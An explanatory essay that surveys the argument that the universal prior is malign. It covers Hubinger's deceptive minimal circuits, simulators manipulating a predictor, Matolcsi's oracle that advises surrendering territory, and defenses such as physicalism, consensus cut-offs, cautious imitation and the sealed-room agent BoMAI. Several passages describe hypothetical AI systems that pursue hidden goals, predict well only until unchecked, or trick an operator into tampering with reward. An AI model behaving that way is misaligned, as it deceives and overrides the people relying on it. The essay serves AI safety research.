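Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2019 post, "Are minimal circuits deceptive?", that even a strict preference for speed could leave room for something with goals of its own. *Malign Prior Arguments* lists this post. The minimal circuit for a task is the smallest network of logic gates that performs it. In a circuit without loops, each gate operates once, so keeping the circuit small also limits the total computation.

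According to Xu's summary, Hubinger's main point is that a fast program can run another program that isn't especially fast. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the quickest way to classify some pictures is to search for a suitable neural network and then run it. Testing 1,000 networks takes 1,000 units of time, and the first one that works takes 50 units to run, for a total of 1,050. Another network runs in only 10 units, but finding it means testing 2,000 networks, for a total of 2,010. The fastest program overall therefore uses the slower network. That network does 40 units of computation that the task doesn't need, and it could use them to pursue some other aim.

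The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that, for some tasks, the fastest method is to search for a program and run it. The second is that making the search prefer fast programs takes more time than it saves. The third is that some of the programs such a search finds do well because doing well serves their aims. If all three hold, a minimal circuit could be malign, but this doesn't establish how often that happens. Forty units of spare computation might be enough for a little planning, but not for the evolution of a civilization, so the argument supports a worry about goal-directed programs inside a predictor, not about simulated universes.

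Later writers haven't settled the question. A 2022 post that links to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* takes the opposite view in its title, "The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive", about a prior that rewards both short and fast programs. A plausible reason to agree is that a deceptive program has to work out what its users expect and whether to depart from it, while an honest one only has to work out what they expect. *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, an unfinished survey of five documents on whether trained systems tend to acquire harmful goals, finds the arguments inconclusive. Its author objects that even if intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, this doesn't show that harmful goals are likely. The author also thinks there may be a general reason why systems that first learn to predict data and then receive further training are controllable.

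### Neural networks

Training a neural network favors some explanations of the data over others, so it has an implicit prior. In 2020, Christiano extended his argument to such priors. According to Christiano, a good hypothesis can appear in a broad prior either directly, as a program that describes the world, or indirectly, through a program containing a reasoner that has a better prior and uses it to work out the hypothesis.

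The indirect route can be shorter because a reasoner can rule out most hypotheses before it sees any data. For example, it can ignore worlds in which nobody exists to ask the question. Suppose the correct account of some data takes 1,500 bits in the outer prior but only 1,000 in the reasoner's. If the reasoner itself takes 300 bits to specify, the indirect route takes 1,300 bits, which is 200 fewer than the direct route. This is the same as the camera comparison, except that the reasoner doesn't need a universe to evolve in.

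Christiano has two concerns about such a reasoner. It might answer the questions it trained on well but do badly on other questions that people care about. Or it might have unrelated goals and predict well only because that serves them, until nobody can check its predictions. The second concern assumes that training can find a reasoner, that one is simple to specify under the network's implicit prior, and that many different goals lead to good predictions during training. Christiano argues for these assumptions but doesn't test them in any trained network. He considers the problem a huge obstacle in theory but says it is unclear how serious it is in practice. He prefers to give the system a better prior from the start.

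A commenter on Xu's post, who considers efficiency decisive in practical AI, expects trouble from optimizers inside trained systems but doubts they will look like aliens in the Game of Life. This seems right. The argument about neural networks still relies on the idea that a reasoner can be a short route to good predictions, but it doesn't require $10^{120}$ steps of computation. Evidence that nobody could ever run a rival universe therefore doesn't count against the claim about networks, which needs its own support.

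### A predictor weaker than its hypotheses

Christiano doesn't expect the malignity of the universal prior to matter much in realistic cases. In his exchange with Wentworth, he traces the problem to a situation that people should avoid anyway, in which a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses. A predictor that finds and runs something far more intelligent than itself would have done better to use that computing power to become more intelligent. Deleting the malign hypotheses would only make it weaker and put it at a greater disadvantage against systems that kept theirs.

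The defender in nostalgebraist's thread similarly argues that if a predictor already used its computing power as efficiently as possible, no program inside it could predict better than the alternatives, so this kind of manipulation would not work. Real predictors are less efficient than that, so a reasoner inside one may still have some advantage.

Someone in the exchange with Wentworth objects that a predictor can reason about its attackers without running them, as the Holy One does, and that this wastes very little. Christiano agrees that this is better but still considers it a bad way to learn about the world. He says the predictor could learn what those agents know and apply it directly, instead of reasoning about how they reason about the world.

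In her review, Kosoy says she thinks that talking about universal priors creates the illusion that the problem comes from unlimited computing power. In her view, a speed prior or a neural network doesn't protect a Cartesian system that can reason well enough about other universes. A system that can't yet reason this way might be safe, but she considers it very dangerous to rely on this, because the protection disappears as the system becomes more capable.

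## The same reasoning without a universal prior

A predictor can reach the Holy One's conclusion without a universal prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi restates Christiano's argument in terms of an oracle, a system that answers questions about the future. He counts simulated copies of the oracle instead of bits. He doesn't claim the ideas are new, and thinks a reader could piece them together from scattered forum comments.

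### The oracle and the border dispute

In Matolcsi's story, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always tries honestly to predict what people will observe after a decision. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory, and humanity has to give in or go to war. People ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve, looking back in ten years, of how they handled the crisis if they fight, and how likely if they concede.

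War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation, because humanity would very probably win and the demands are burdensome and unjust. But the oracle also considers its own situation. Simulating only an oracle and its observations takes little computation. If some civilizations run such simulations of important decisions, there could be millions of simulated oracles for every real one. The oracle concludes that it is probably simulated. It has never seen the simulators intervene, but they might be waiting until it has answered.

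The oracle then asks why anyone would simulate it. One natural reason is to influence real oracles, which will reason the same way and also expect to be simulated. The oracle estimates which values are common among civilizations that could run such simulations, and finds the aliens' values more typical than humanity's. It concludes that the simulators probably favor concession and would show a simulated oracle an approving president after a concession and a disapproving one after a war. It therefore predicts that concession is more likely to win approval. The real oracle reasons the same way and gives real people the same advice.

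A commenter objects that the oracle makes an elementary error by deciding that it is in a simulation and then picking whatever earns a reward there. Matolcsi replies that most beings in the oracle's position are simulated, and that the oracle is only reporting what it expects to observe, not seeking a reward.

### What replaces program length

The story depends on five premises:

1. Simulations of an oracle at a decisive moment are so cheap that the copies outnumber the originals.
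2. Many of the civilizations that run them want to influence real decisions.
3. The oracle can estimate what those civilizations want better than a coin flip could.
4. It reports the probabilities of its own future observations.
5. People act on its report.

The first premise replaces the claims about program length:

| | Christiano's version | Matolcsi's version |
|---|---|---|
| The simulators' world | has a short description, so it has a lot of weight | is large, so it can afford a lot of computation |
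| Their simulations | perhaps only one, in a place with a short description | a great many |
| What decides the forecast | bits for the rival against bits for the honest hypothesis | simulated copies against real ones |

Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same. In his view, it hardly matters whether civilizations can arise in very simple worlds, whether they can control the places that short output rules read, or how anyone could use a prior that can't be computed. If any of these is a problem, the simulators can live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, and the oracle needs only reasonable guesses about them. This also avoids nostalgebraist's objection that the inhabitants can't simulate a user of the exact prior.

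Without a universal prior, the oracle has to assume that every copy counts equally. An infinite universe contains infinitely many real copies and infinitely many simulated ones, so their proportions are undefined until somebody assigns weights. A universal prior can supply the weights, but under it, packing more copies into one computer doesn't increase the simulators' total weight. Copies that take few resources to run therefore help the simulators in Matolcsi's version but not in Christiano's, so support for one version doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

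Matolcsi finds it strange to weight moments by how easy they are to describe. A friend who accepts the idea told him that humanity's souls must have benefited when people created the hottest object in the known universe, because anyone near such a landmark is easier to point to. (A commenter answered that the hottest known objects are still astronomical.)

In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Wyeth considered Matolcsi's version the correct generalization but doubted that either version applies to us or to real oracles, since intuition very easily gets description lengths wrong. He added that the original argument is no stronger, because nobody has made its appeals to description length mathematically rigorous. When another reader later asked why he was so certain, he replied that he had since changed his mind and linked to his post on the subject.

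### The farmer's evidence

Matolcsi thinks two things went wrong. The first is that the oracle and its users have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation. In the story, a poor farmer asks why the oracle has handed his planet to the enemy, and it explains that it is probably in a simulation built to influence oracles. The farmer objects that nobody would simulate his life in detail for that purpose. The oracle replies that this would be a good point if his life did exist in detail, but it has heard only one sentence from him, and the simulation may contain nothing more of him than that.

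Suppose there is one real world and 1,000 simulations that contain only the oracle. The oracle's probability of being in the real world is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The farmer exists only in the real world, so his probability is 1. Both have reasoned correctly, but the farmer is affected by a decision based on the oracle's probability.

Kosoy makes a similar point about her own story. The simulation hypothesis may convince the Holy One, but it should be less convincing to a milkmaid, because simulators who want influence have little reason to target her. An AI and its user could both study the question competently and still disagree.

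### Probabilities and stakes

The second mistake, which Matolcsi considers more important, is that people asked for a probability when they needed to know how much each outcome mattered. Suppose the 1,000 simulations contain all of humanity, so that the farmer's probability of being real is also 0.1%. The users now agree with the oracle about this probability, but they should still not follow its forecast. Their decision about the border affects the future of a large region of space if they are in the real world, but only whatever the simulators have chosen to provide if they are in a simulation.

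Suppose each simulated decision has stakes of 1 and the real one has stakes of 1,000,000. Suppose also that the president approves only of concession in the simulations and only of war in the real world.

| Choice | Copies in which the president approves | Probability of approval | Total stakes in those copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 1,000 | 1,000/1,001, or 99.9% | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 |
| Fight | 1 | 1/1,001, or 0.1% | 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 |

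The oracle is 1,000 times as likely to be in a simulation, where conceding is better, as in the real world, where war is better. All the copies of the oracle reason alike, so they make the same recommendation in all 1,001 places. If they recommend conceding, they do well in the simulations, where a total of 1,000 is at stake, and badly in the real world, where 1,000,000 is at stake. The total stakes therefore favor war by 1,000 to 1.

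If there are N simulations with stakes of s each, and the real decision has stakes of S, then

$$\text{probability favors the simulators if } N > 1, \qquad \text{stakes favor them if } Ns > S$$

Two simulations are enough to turn the oracle's forecast in the simulators' favor. To outweigh the stakes of the real decision, the simulators need more than a million of these small simulations, or fewer but more valuable ones. Matolcsi thinks the real decision will usually have far higher stakes, because whoever controls a real region of space can also run millions of simulations there. He accepts that a simulation in a huge universe might matter more than a real decision in a small one, but deciding well in the huge universe itself would then matter even more.

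He applies the same reasoning to himself. While writing about simulations, he thinks he is probably in one that will end when he finishes, and that there is a decent chance he will see a message of thanks in the sky before it does. He would still turn down a $100 bet on the message, because money would be worthless to him if the simulation were about to end. He therefore bets roughly as he would if he were sure he lived in the real world.

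One commenter objects that expected values are no safer than probabilities, because calculating them also requires a prior over worlds, and the choice of prior is partly up to us. Matolcsi answers that even with an objective prior, someone could change our probabilities by making copies of us, but our expected values would hardly change, because we don't care much about a tiny simulation. If simulators offered something of real value, either in a large simulation or in their own world, he thinks it would be a fair deal and we should take it into account. The formula above supports him as long as s is small, but to use it we must already know how to measure the stakes.

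### Can the oracle know what simulators want?

Several of Matolcsi's readers doubt the third premise. One compares the oracle to the victim of a Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises infinite resources outside the simulation. An agent that took such offers seriously would soon lose everything, so the commenter expects training to remove this way of thinking long before AI systems become superhuman. The commenter also sees no reason to assume the simulators side with the aliens. Humans who had won the war might run simulations too, to push the oracle back.

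Matolcsi agrees that training won't produce such an oracle, and calls the scenario mostly a fun thought experiment. But he thinks the oracle could infer something about what the simulators want. Whatever they value, they would all gain if people handed power to an AI that worked out the distribution of simulators' values and served those values. More simulators would presumably support that than oppose it.

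Another commenter replies that civilizations with almost any values would want more computing power, so the fact that someone is simulating you tells you almost nothing about what they want. Matolcsi expects a superintelligence to learn at least a little, and thinks any information is enough. In the example, suppose 510 of the simulations reward concession and 490 reward war. The forecasts are

$$P(\text{approval}\mid\text{concede}) = \frac{510}{1{,}001} \approx 50.9\%, \qquad P(\text{approval}\mid\text{fight}) = \frac{491}{1{,}001} \approx 49.1\%$$

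A small imbalance is enough to make a user who always picks the higher number concede. A more careful user would notice that the forecasts are almost equal even though ordinary evidence strongly favors war. If nearly all simulators wanted the same thing, the user would get no such warning from the forecast.

### Kosoy's three conditions

In her review of Xu's post, Kosoy also argues that the danger doesn't depend on the universal prior. She thinks three features of a predictor matter. The first is a preference for simple explanations, which any powerful agent needs and which leads the predictor to take simple universes seriously. The second is enough reasoning power to work out what civilizations in those universes would simulate. The third is a Cartesian standpoint, from which the predictor has to explain why it receives this stream of data and not another. The hypothesis that a simulator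 chose the stream can explain this with simpler bridge rules. Kosoy therefore thinks a robust defense probably has to remove the Cartesian standpoint, as infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to do.

This would deal with Matolcsi's first problem, since a predictor that assumed the farmer existed wouldn't suppose that it was alone in a simulation. It wouldn't by itself deal with the second, because with 1,000 simulations of all humanity, the predictor could take everyone into account and still give users a probability that leads them to the wrong decision.

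A commenter on Kosoy's review finds the Holy One's reasoning weird by human standards. The commenter says that people care far more about those in front of them than about abstract hypotheses, and can't imagine an argument about other universes that would justify stabbing a family member. Kosoy asks the commenter to imagine being highly confident that simulators will send the whole family to heaven if the stabbing happens and to hell if it doesn't. Kosoy grants that the stabbing would still feel wrong, but points out that cutting people open also feels wrong, and surgeons do it for their patients' good.

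The commenter then doubts that anyone could be more than 95% confident in such an argument, because they would always be unsure whether to trust this kind of reasoning at all. Kosoy thinks this doubt only reflects how little we know about the subject, and that we might feel differently if the study of other civilizations explained the precise values of constants in our physics and nothing else did. That seems right, but no one has found such an explanation, and there may not be one. The commenter's doubt is reasonable for people today, but it applies less to a predictor that has studied these questions much further, or to one whose designers gave it a prior without that sort of caution.

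### Manipulation or correct belief?

The same commenter asks Kosoy whether she would believe the simulators' story herself if she studied it for long enough. If so, she would seem to be on their side, and if not, an equally intelligent AI shouldn't believe it either. Wyeth had earlier expressed a similar view, that a well-reasoned belief in simulators isn't the result of an attack. Kosoy answers that what is reasonable to believe depends on who you are, as with the Holy One and the milkmaid.

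Matolcsi's example suggests a different answer, because the oracle's belief can be correct and still result from manipulation. Of the 1,001 copies that believe they are simulated, 1,000 are right. The simulators created those 1,000 so that the remaining one would be wrong. Another of Matolcsi's commenters calls the oracle defective, because people wanted one that predicts the real world and got one that predicts well only in simulations. So even if Wyeth's earlier view was right about what the oracle should believe, people shouldn't necessarily act on its forecasts.

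In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth says the mistake is in the universal prior itself. He draws a comparison with a person who is astonished to be a thinking being and not a rock, and who is in effect arguing for a divine designer. Wyeth shortens this argument to "I think, therefore God exists" and notes that Descartes in a sense tried to make it.

The mistake can be illustrated in bits, with invented numbers. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe a creator, and 30 bits to explain without one why you are a thinking being rather than some other object. The creator hypothesis saves those 30 bits, so it is 10 bits shorter overall. But only a thinking being could ask the question. Anyone who takes this into account has nothing left to explain, which makes the creator hypothesis 20 bits longer. Wyeth originally expected Occam's razor to protect a Solomonoff predictor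 from this argument, but the predictor's prior doesn't take into account that only a thinking being could ask.

Matolcsi's oracle needn't make this mistake. It can correctly treat only computers and brains as forecasters and still conclude that most of the computers asked about this border are simulated. The designer comparison is therefore an objection to Christiano's version but not to Matolcsi's, which depends on the number of copies.

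That number depends on how many civilizations want to deceive others, so nostalgebraist's point that the deceivers and the deceived are in the same position applies here too. Nostalgebraist also argues that deception works only if it is common, which matters especially for an oracle that considers what civilizations typically do and never looks at any particular one. If most civilizations refrained from deception, a single one that ran simulations anyway would gain nothing, because no such oracle would take it into account. Civilizations that reason alike could all decide against deception.

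The symmetry is imperfect, though. A civilization that has already made its most important decisions no longer depends on an oracle, so it could deceive younger civilizations with little risk to itself. It would refrain only if it reasoned as though it were choosing for civilizations at every stage, including its own past. Some civilizations probably would reason this way, but Matolcsi's argument requires only that enough of them don't.

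### When the goal has to be learned

In an early exchange on LessWrong, participants discussed whether an AI could protect itself by giving more weight to decisions with higher stakes. One participant argued that Christiano's problem extends beyond unusual designs that use a universal prior. Any realistic AI has to reason about the world abstractly because the world is too complex to emulate. If such an AI finds good reason to think that an alien superintelligence, Mu, has a strong incentive to simulate it, it should believe that it is probably in Mu's simulation.

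The participant agreed that considering the stakes solves part of the problem. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that does best across all the situations it might be in, without first narrowing them down with its observations. It can act as if it is outside the simulation because its copies outside have much more influence. An agent may not need the full theory if its choices matter far less in the simulations than in the real world.

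But this works only if the agent already knows what it values. If it has to learn its goal through inverse reinforcement learning, by inferring what people want from how they behave, Mu can attack the learning process. The agent might come to believe that the people it observes are "mumans", beings that share Mu's values and act like humans only to take over the learning process. It would then adopt Mu's goals while trying to serve those people.

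In the border example, the figure of 1,000,000 assumes human values. Suppose that by Mu's values, each simulated decision is worth 10,000 and the real one is still worth 1,000,000. The 1,000 simulations are then worth 10,000,000, ten times as much as the real decision, so the stakes favor conceding. The agent can't use the stakes to choose between the two sets of values, because it has to choose a set of values before it can calculate the stakes.

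The reply accepted most of this. Updateless decision theory fixes some of the possible problems, but every credible proposal for recovering a goal from data still relies on something like a universal prior. Both sides considered this a weak point of current theory, but they disagreed about how severe the problem was and whether a deeper understanding would remove it.

Someone else in the thread asked why the agent couldn't ignore Mu. Mu can tamper only with the data of simulated agents, so a real agent that refused to consider simulations would learn the correct goal from real people. But nobody knows how to specify which hypotheses to ignore, and the questioner accepted this answer. A filter would have to distinguish a program that computes the office from one that computes another world in which somebody computes the office, even though both print the same record.

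## Changes to the predictor that reduce the risk

Nobody knows how to write a filter that recognizes rival hypotheses, so the proposed defenses change the predictor in other ways. Some reduce the rivals' advantage in bits, and others limit what could be gained from that advantage.

### A machine that outsiders can't predict

Part of the rivals' advantage is the lexical update, which they get by concentrating on predictors whose universal machine makes their own world simple. Xu suggests in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the machine be chosen using very precise historical data. The camera's owner might use the last digits of 10,000 old temperature readings. To learn which machine she uses, the inhabitants would have to simulate that history exactly, which would take a lot of computation. If they can't predict the machine, no civilization gets a large advantage from the choice of machine,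 and they might all lose interest in her decision.

Xu points out that this assumes precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true for every world. It also assumes that civilizations in different worlds can't coordinate. If they could, they might agree to pursue a shared aim through whichever world the chosen machine favored.

The first assumption looks weak for an exact universal prior. A rival already has to reproduce the camera's whole record without error, and inhabitants who can do that can probably work out some old temperature readings too. The defense makes the attack more work for them, but it doesn't make their program longer.

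Even if choosing the universal machine at random works, it removes only the lexical update, which Xu guesses is worth 20 to 30 bits. A rival with a 50-bit lead would still be 20 to 30 bits ahead. The choice matters only if the machines differ substantially, and then an unlucky draw could make the honest hypothesis much longer.

### Hypotheses without bridge rules

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism changes what a hypothesis has to describe. A Cartesian hypothesis has to output the predictor's data, so it needs a bridge rule to find the data in the world it describes. A physicalist hypothesis describes only the physical world and its connection with mathematical facts, such as what various programs would output. Under the theory, this description determines which programs the world runs, including the agent's source code. The agent finds itself by checking which inputs the world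 runs that code on, so the hypothesis doesn't need to include an address.

Physics can reveal which programs are running. For example, a calculator that multiplies two large numbers would display something different if their product were different, so its physical state depends on the answer. A stone on the desk would look the same whatever the product was. Kosoy and Appel's "bridge transform" makes this idea precise. It allows any change to the programs' outputs that preserves the facts reflected in the physical state, and if a program's output can't change, the world runs that program.

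The test requires a kind of uncertainty that a single probability distribution can't express. With ordinary probabilities, the result of the transform is more or less that every program is always running. Infra-Bayesianism instead uses sets of distributions and evaluates a policy by the worst case in the set.

Kosoy and Appel think this would also correct other mistakes that Cartesian agents make. For example, "all the camera's pixels turn black" is a simple event in the data, so a hypothesis in which the world behaves differently after that event is only slightly longer than one in which it doesn't. A Cartesian agent therefore takes seriously the possibility that throwing a towel over its camera will change the laws of physics. But in physical terms, covering the camera is a complicated event with no special importance.

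The agent's goals could reintroduce the need for bridge rules. If an agent values paperclips, it seems to need a rule that translates each physical theory into facts about paperclips. The inhabitants of a rival world could write a fake description of our paperclips somewhere easy to read, which would make the rule for their world short. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by assigning value to the computations a world runs instead of to its physical states.

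In the camera example, physicalism removes the 600-bit pointer from the honest hypothesis and the 250-bit output rule from the rival. As a rough translation, the honest hypothesis then takes 2,000 bits and the rival takes

$$300 + (2{,}000 - g) = 2{,}300 - g$$

The rival leads if g is above 300. But its inhabitants can now save bits only by ignoring entire worlds. Ignoring unimportant sensors within our world no longer saves any, because the honest hypothesis doesn't have to pick out a sensor either.

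Christiano doubts that this is enough. In the comments on Xu's post, he agrees that removing bridge rules takes away one of the malign hypotheses' advantages, but says they still benefit greatly from concentrating on worlds where they can have influence. If worlds with such decisions make up only one part in $2^{350}$ of the prior, then g is 350 and the rival still leads by 50 bits. Another participant asks what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one doesn't. This doesn't fully answer Christiano, because a rival could gain from choosing its targets well even if it explained the laws no better.

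The theory is also unfinished. Kosoy and Appel work with finite sets and a fixed time horizon, and they haven't proved that their agents learn faster than Cartesian ones. Their framework restricts what an agent can value in odd ways that seem to conflict with some ordinary human preferences. Kosoy suspects that a physicalist AI and a physicalist user in the same world would come to agree, unlike the Holy One and the milkmaid, but hasn't proved it.

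A commenter on Kosoy's review doubts that programmers will have such fine control over an AI's hypotheses. Kosoy answers that programmers write the code, and the code determines which hypotheses work. Her answer is more convincing for a system built around an explicit list of hypotheses than for a trained neural network. Designers also can't safely leave the system to discover physicalism by itself. Kosoy thinks a Cartesian agent could do so by adopting a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent, whose goal is to be a likely hypothesis. The predictor would then contain another agent with its own aims in place of the malign simulators.

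### Universal induction inside the world

In other recent work, Wyeth and Hutter make the predictor part of the world in a different sense. Their "joint AIXI" uses one universal prior for its actions and its observations, so the same program has to explain both. They prove that it can fail if an adversary chooses the actions, even in a very simple environment where each reward bit copies the agent's last action. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment. However, each hypothesis still has to print the agent's history, so a program that computes a world still needs a bridge rule.

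They think more highly of a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, which allows an agent to be as computable as the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also extends Hutter's framework to an agent inside its environment. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), a project that Wyeth co-mentored, studies prediction alone and proves that a reflective universal predictor can learn rules that cover only part of its data. For example, it can learn that every second bit repeats the one before it when the other bits follow no rule, which the ordinary universal prior can fail to learn.

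The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis belongs to the class that the predictor already considers, so the predictor can't do much worse. For a deterministic rule that takes K bits to describe, and is always right where it applies,

$$\sum_{t\ \text{covered by the rule}} \log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(x_t \mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})} \;\le\; K + C$$

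Here $\xi$ is the predictor's probability for the bit that appears, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule.

This bound could be much tighter than the camera's allowance of 2,600 bits, because a rule about one part of the screen can be far shorter than a program for the whole world. If K is 70 and C is 30, the predictor can lose at most 100 bits on everything the rule covers. But a false forecast from a rival with a 50-bit lead adds only 50 bits of loss, so this bound doesn't rule it out either.

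Reflection might even help the inhabitants. Nostalgebraist objected that no program can compute the forecasts of an exact universal prior. In the reflective version, a world can contain the same oracle as the predictor, and programs that use it can compute the predictor's forecasts to any desired accuracy. So although the theorem gives the owner a better error bound, the oracle removes one obstacle to manipulation.

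### Choosing by consequences

Christiano thinks that ruling out malign hypotheses requires changing how the agent makes decisions. In the comments on Xu's post, he describes an agent that chooses actions by their expected utility and uses induction only to learn how its decisions relate to that utility. Something like a universal prior might still appear in the definition of utility, but the agent's own experiences would have no special role in it. Malign hypotheses could then dominate the agent's forecast of what it will see without dominating its view of what matters. Weighing stakes, as in the border dispute, is a simple case of this.

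The other participant replies that physicalism already does something similar, because it evaluates whole policies and doesn't forecast the agent's experiences. Kosoy and Appel add the restriction that the agent takes responsibility for its response to a history only if the world really runs its code on every earlier part of that history. Without this restriction, the agent would have to consider copies of itself with invented memories, so it couldn't trust its own memory, which it needs in order to learn.

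This change, like weighing stakes, doesn't protect an agent that has to learn its utility from its own data, and Christiano thinks such an agent is vulnerable even without bridge rules. The camera's owner would also lose a forecast that she could later compare with the camera's record, and get a recommendation instead.

### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

A predictor could keep its universal prior but act only when its leading hypotheses agree. If they disagreed, it would stop and ask someone. A false forecast would then do no harm as long as the honest hypothesis was among the leaders.

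However, the honest hypothesis may be too far behind to count as one. Suppose the rivals hold 99.9999999% of the probability, which leaves one part in a billion for everything else. The gap in bits is

$$\log_2 10^9 \approx 29.9$$

A rule that uses only hypotheses with at least a billionth of the probability works only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the rivals. Christiano uses this figure in the comments on Xu's post, where he argues that physicalism doesn't bring the honest hypothesis close enough. If the rivals lead by 50 bits, the honest hypothesis has only about $2^{-50}$ of the probability, and the rule excludes it.

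The owner could lower the cut-off, but then more hypotheses would disagree for arbitrary reasons. For example, a copy of the leading program with an added instruction to reverse its output at one moment is about 30 bits longer than the original if the moment takes 20 bits to describe. The record can't rule out this copy before that moment, so a predictor with a cut-off 30 bits below the leader has to stop and ask.

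At most about two million moments have descriptions of 20 bits or less. With a cut-off 50 bits below the leader, a program like this can stop the predictor at moments with descriptions of 40 bits or less, and there are at most about two trillion of those. Lowering the cut-off by one more bit roughly doubles the number of such moments.

Kosoy makes a similar point about an AI that stops whenever its motives conflict. It will always stop if every tiny conflict counts, but if it ignores small ones, the malign hypotheses will outweigh the others, because a Cartesian agent considers them so much more likely.

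### Imitating a person and asking for help

Michael Cohen's later work on imitation applies this idea to a system that learns by watching a human demonstrator. The system keeps a set of leading models of how that person acts, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose there are two such models, and one gives actions A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the other gives them 20% and 80%. The system does A with probability 20% and B with probability 10%. The remaining 70% of the time, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

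The main result is that events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator were acting stay unlikely when the learner acts. This requires the true model of the demonstrator to be one of the leaders. If it is, the lowest probability for an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. Multiplying over a sequence of actions h, and assuming that the environment responds to both in the same way,

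$$P(\text{learner produces } h \text{ without asking}) \le P(\text{demonstrator produces } h)$$

Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a disaster shows that the learner is no more likely than the demonstrator to cause one without asking for help. Whenever the learner asks, the demonstrator chooses what to do.

The true model must start with some weight w, and the cut-off must be low enough to keep it. If the leaders are all the models with at least a share α of the probability, the chance that the true model ever falls below the cut-off is at most α/w. A true model of 2,600 bits starts with a weight of $2^{-2600}$, so a cut-off of $2^{-2610}$ limits this risk to one in 1,024.

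This blocks the last step of the rivals' plan. If inhabitants imitate the demonstrator perfectly for years and then choose a harmful action, the true model will disagree by giving that action a low probability, and the learner will probably ask for help. The drawback is the number of questions, which depends on how far ahead the rivals are. Cohen's estimates put the inhabitants 51 or 66 bits behind a direct search for important data. If an honest model has a similar lead, a fairly high cut-off would probably be enough. If Christiano is right that the rivals win by a wide margin, the cut-off has to be so low that the learner might ask for help almost all the time.

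### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an agent designed to have no reason to seek power. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types messages to it and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent cares only about rewards in the current episode. Power in the outside world is useless to it because its rewards are final before it can affect anything outside.

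The agent also has to believe this. BoMAI plans with its single most probable model of the world, and if nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, two models might fit its whole record equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, it is the number stored in the memory, which someone outside could alter later. If BoMAI plans with the second model, it has a reason to trick the operator into arranging that alteration.

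Cohen and colleagues therefore choose a prior that penalizes memory. During an episode, a model can use only a small tape of ℓ cells, while between episodes it can use an unlimited one. Its weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that covers only the room can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends, so it should need a shorter tape. Their safety theorem is

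$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode onward, BoMAI's model is always benign}) = 1$$

A model is benign here if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models and that nobody tampers with the computer. It also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during episodes than the true one. A model is accurate if all its future predictions are close to the truth, given how the agent actually behaves.

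If β is 1/1,024, each additional cell adds a penalty of ten bits, so a rival with a 50-bit lead over the honest model loses that lead if it needs five more cells. The penalty can also hurt the honest model. A crude model of the room that needs 100 fewer cells gains 1,000 bits on it, and the honest model has to make up the difference by predicting the data better.

The theorem depends mostly on its assumption about memory. As evidence for it, Cohen and colleagues found that among agents with above-median performance on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is little evidence about a rival whose inhabitants do all their thinking between episodes and leave a compact model of the room on the small tape. The theorem excludes that rival only if its compact model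 still needs more memory than the true one. The theorem also doesn't specify the episode after which the agent is safe.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whose choices it sometimes follows, and that it consults the mentor less and less. But they acknowledge that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, which needn't be correct. They don't consider this dangerous, because the operator can discover a mistake and try again, perhaps by asking in another episode for the best argument against a proposal. That seems reasonable for a research plan that people check carefully, but it is less reassuring for the camera's owner, who wants to run the code outside the room and might not get a second chance.

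### Learning a better prior

Christiano's own proposal is to replace the prior that gives rivals their advantage with one closer to what people believe. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed explanation of the proposal, describes a search for a text or other body of background knowledge, z, that people could use to make predictions. In its simplest form, the search picks the z with the highest value of

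$$\log_2 P_{\text{human}}(z) + \sum_i \log_2 P_{\text{human}}(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

The first term reflects how plausible people find z before seeing the data. The second reflects how well someone who accepted z would predict each known answer $y_i$ from its question $x_i$. People can't judge every case, so they judge random samples, and neural networks learn to imitate their judgments. Once the search has found the best z, people use it to answer a random sample of the new questions, and another network learns to answer the rest in the same way.

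In the camera example, suppose two candidates for z fit the record equally well. One describes how the office works, and people give it a prior probability of one in 1,000. The other describes simulators who are waiting to change the engineers' code, and people give it one in a billion. The first then leads by about 20 bits, even if the second led by 50 bits under the original prior. Under the proposal, code length no longer determines a hypothesis's starting weight, so the simulator hypothesis gains no advantage from a shorter description.

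The difficulty is making z powerful enough to compete with an ordinarily trained network. Christiano suggested that it could be a few pages of assumptions and forecasting methods, or an entire library. Nobody could read the library before every prediction, so people might need another model to summarize it or debate what it implies. They would then judge small pieces of z and could miss a harmful part.

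Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks z will probably be the weights of a neural network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal might then become a version of interpretability research, the study of how to extract what a trained network knows in a form people can understand. Christiano has also moved away from his original idea that a second model would explain a very large z. Beth Barnes, who has worked on the proposal, said that none of the versions they had in mind seemed likely to work, although she thought the direction was right.

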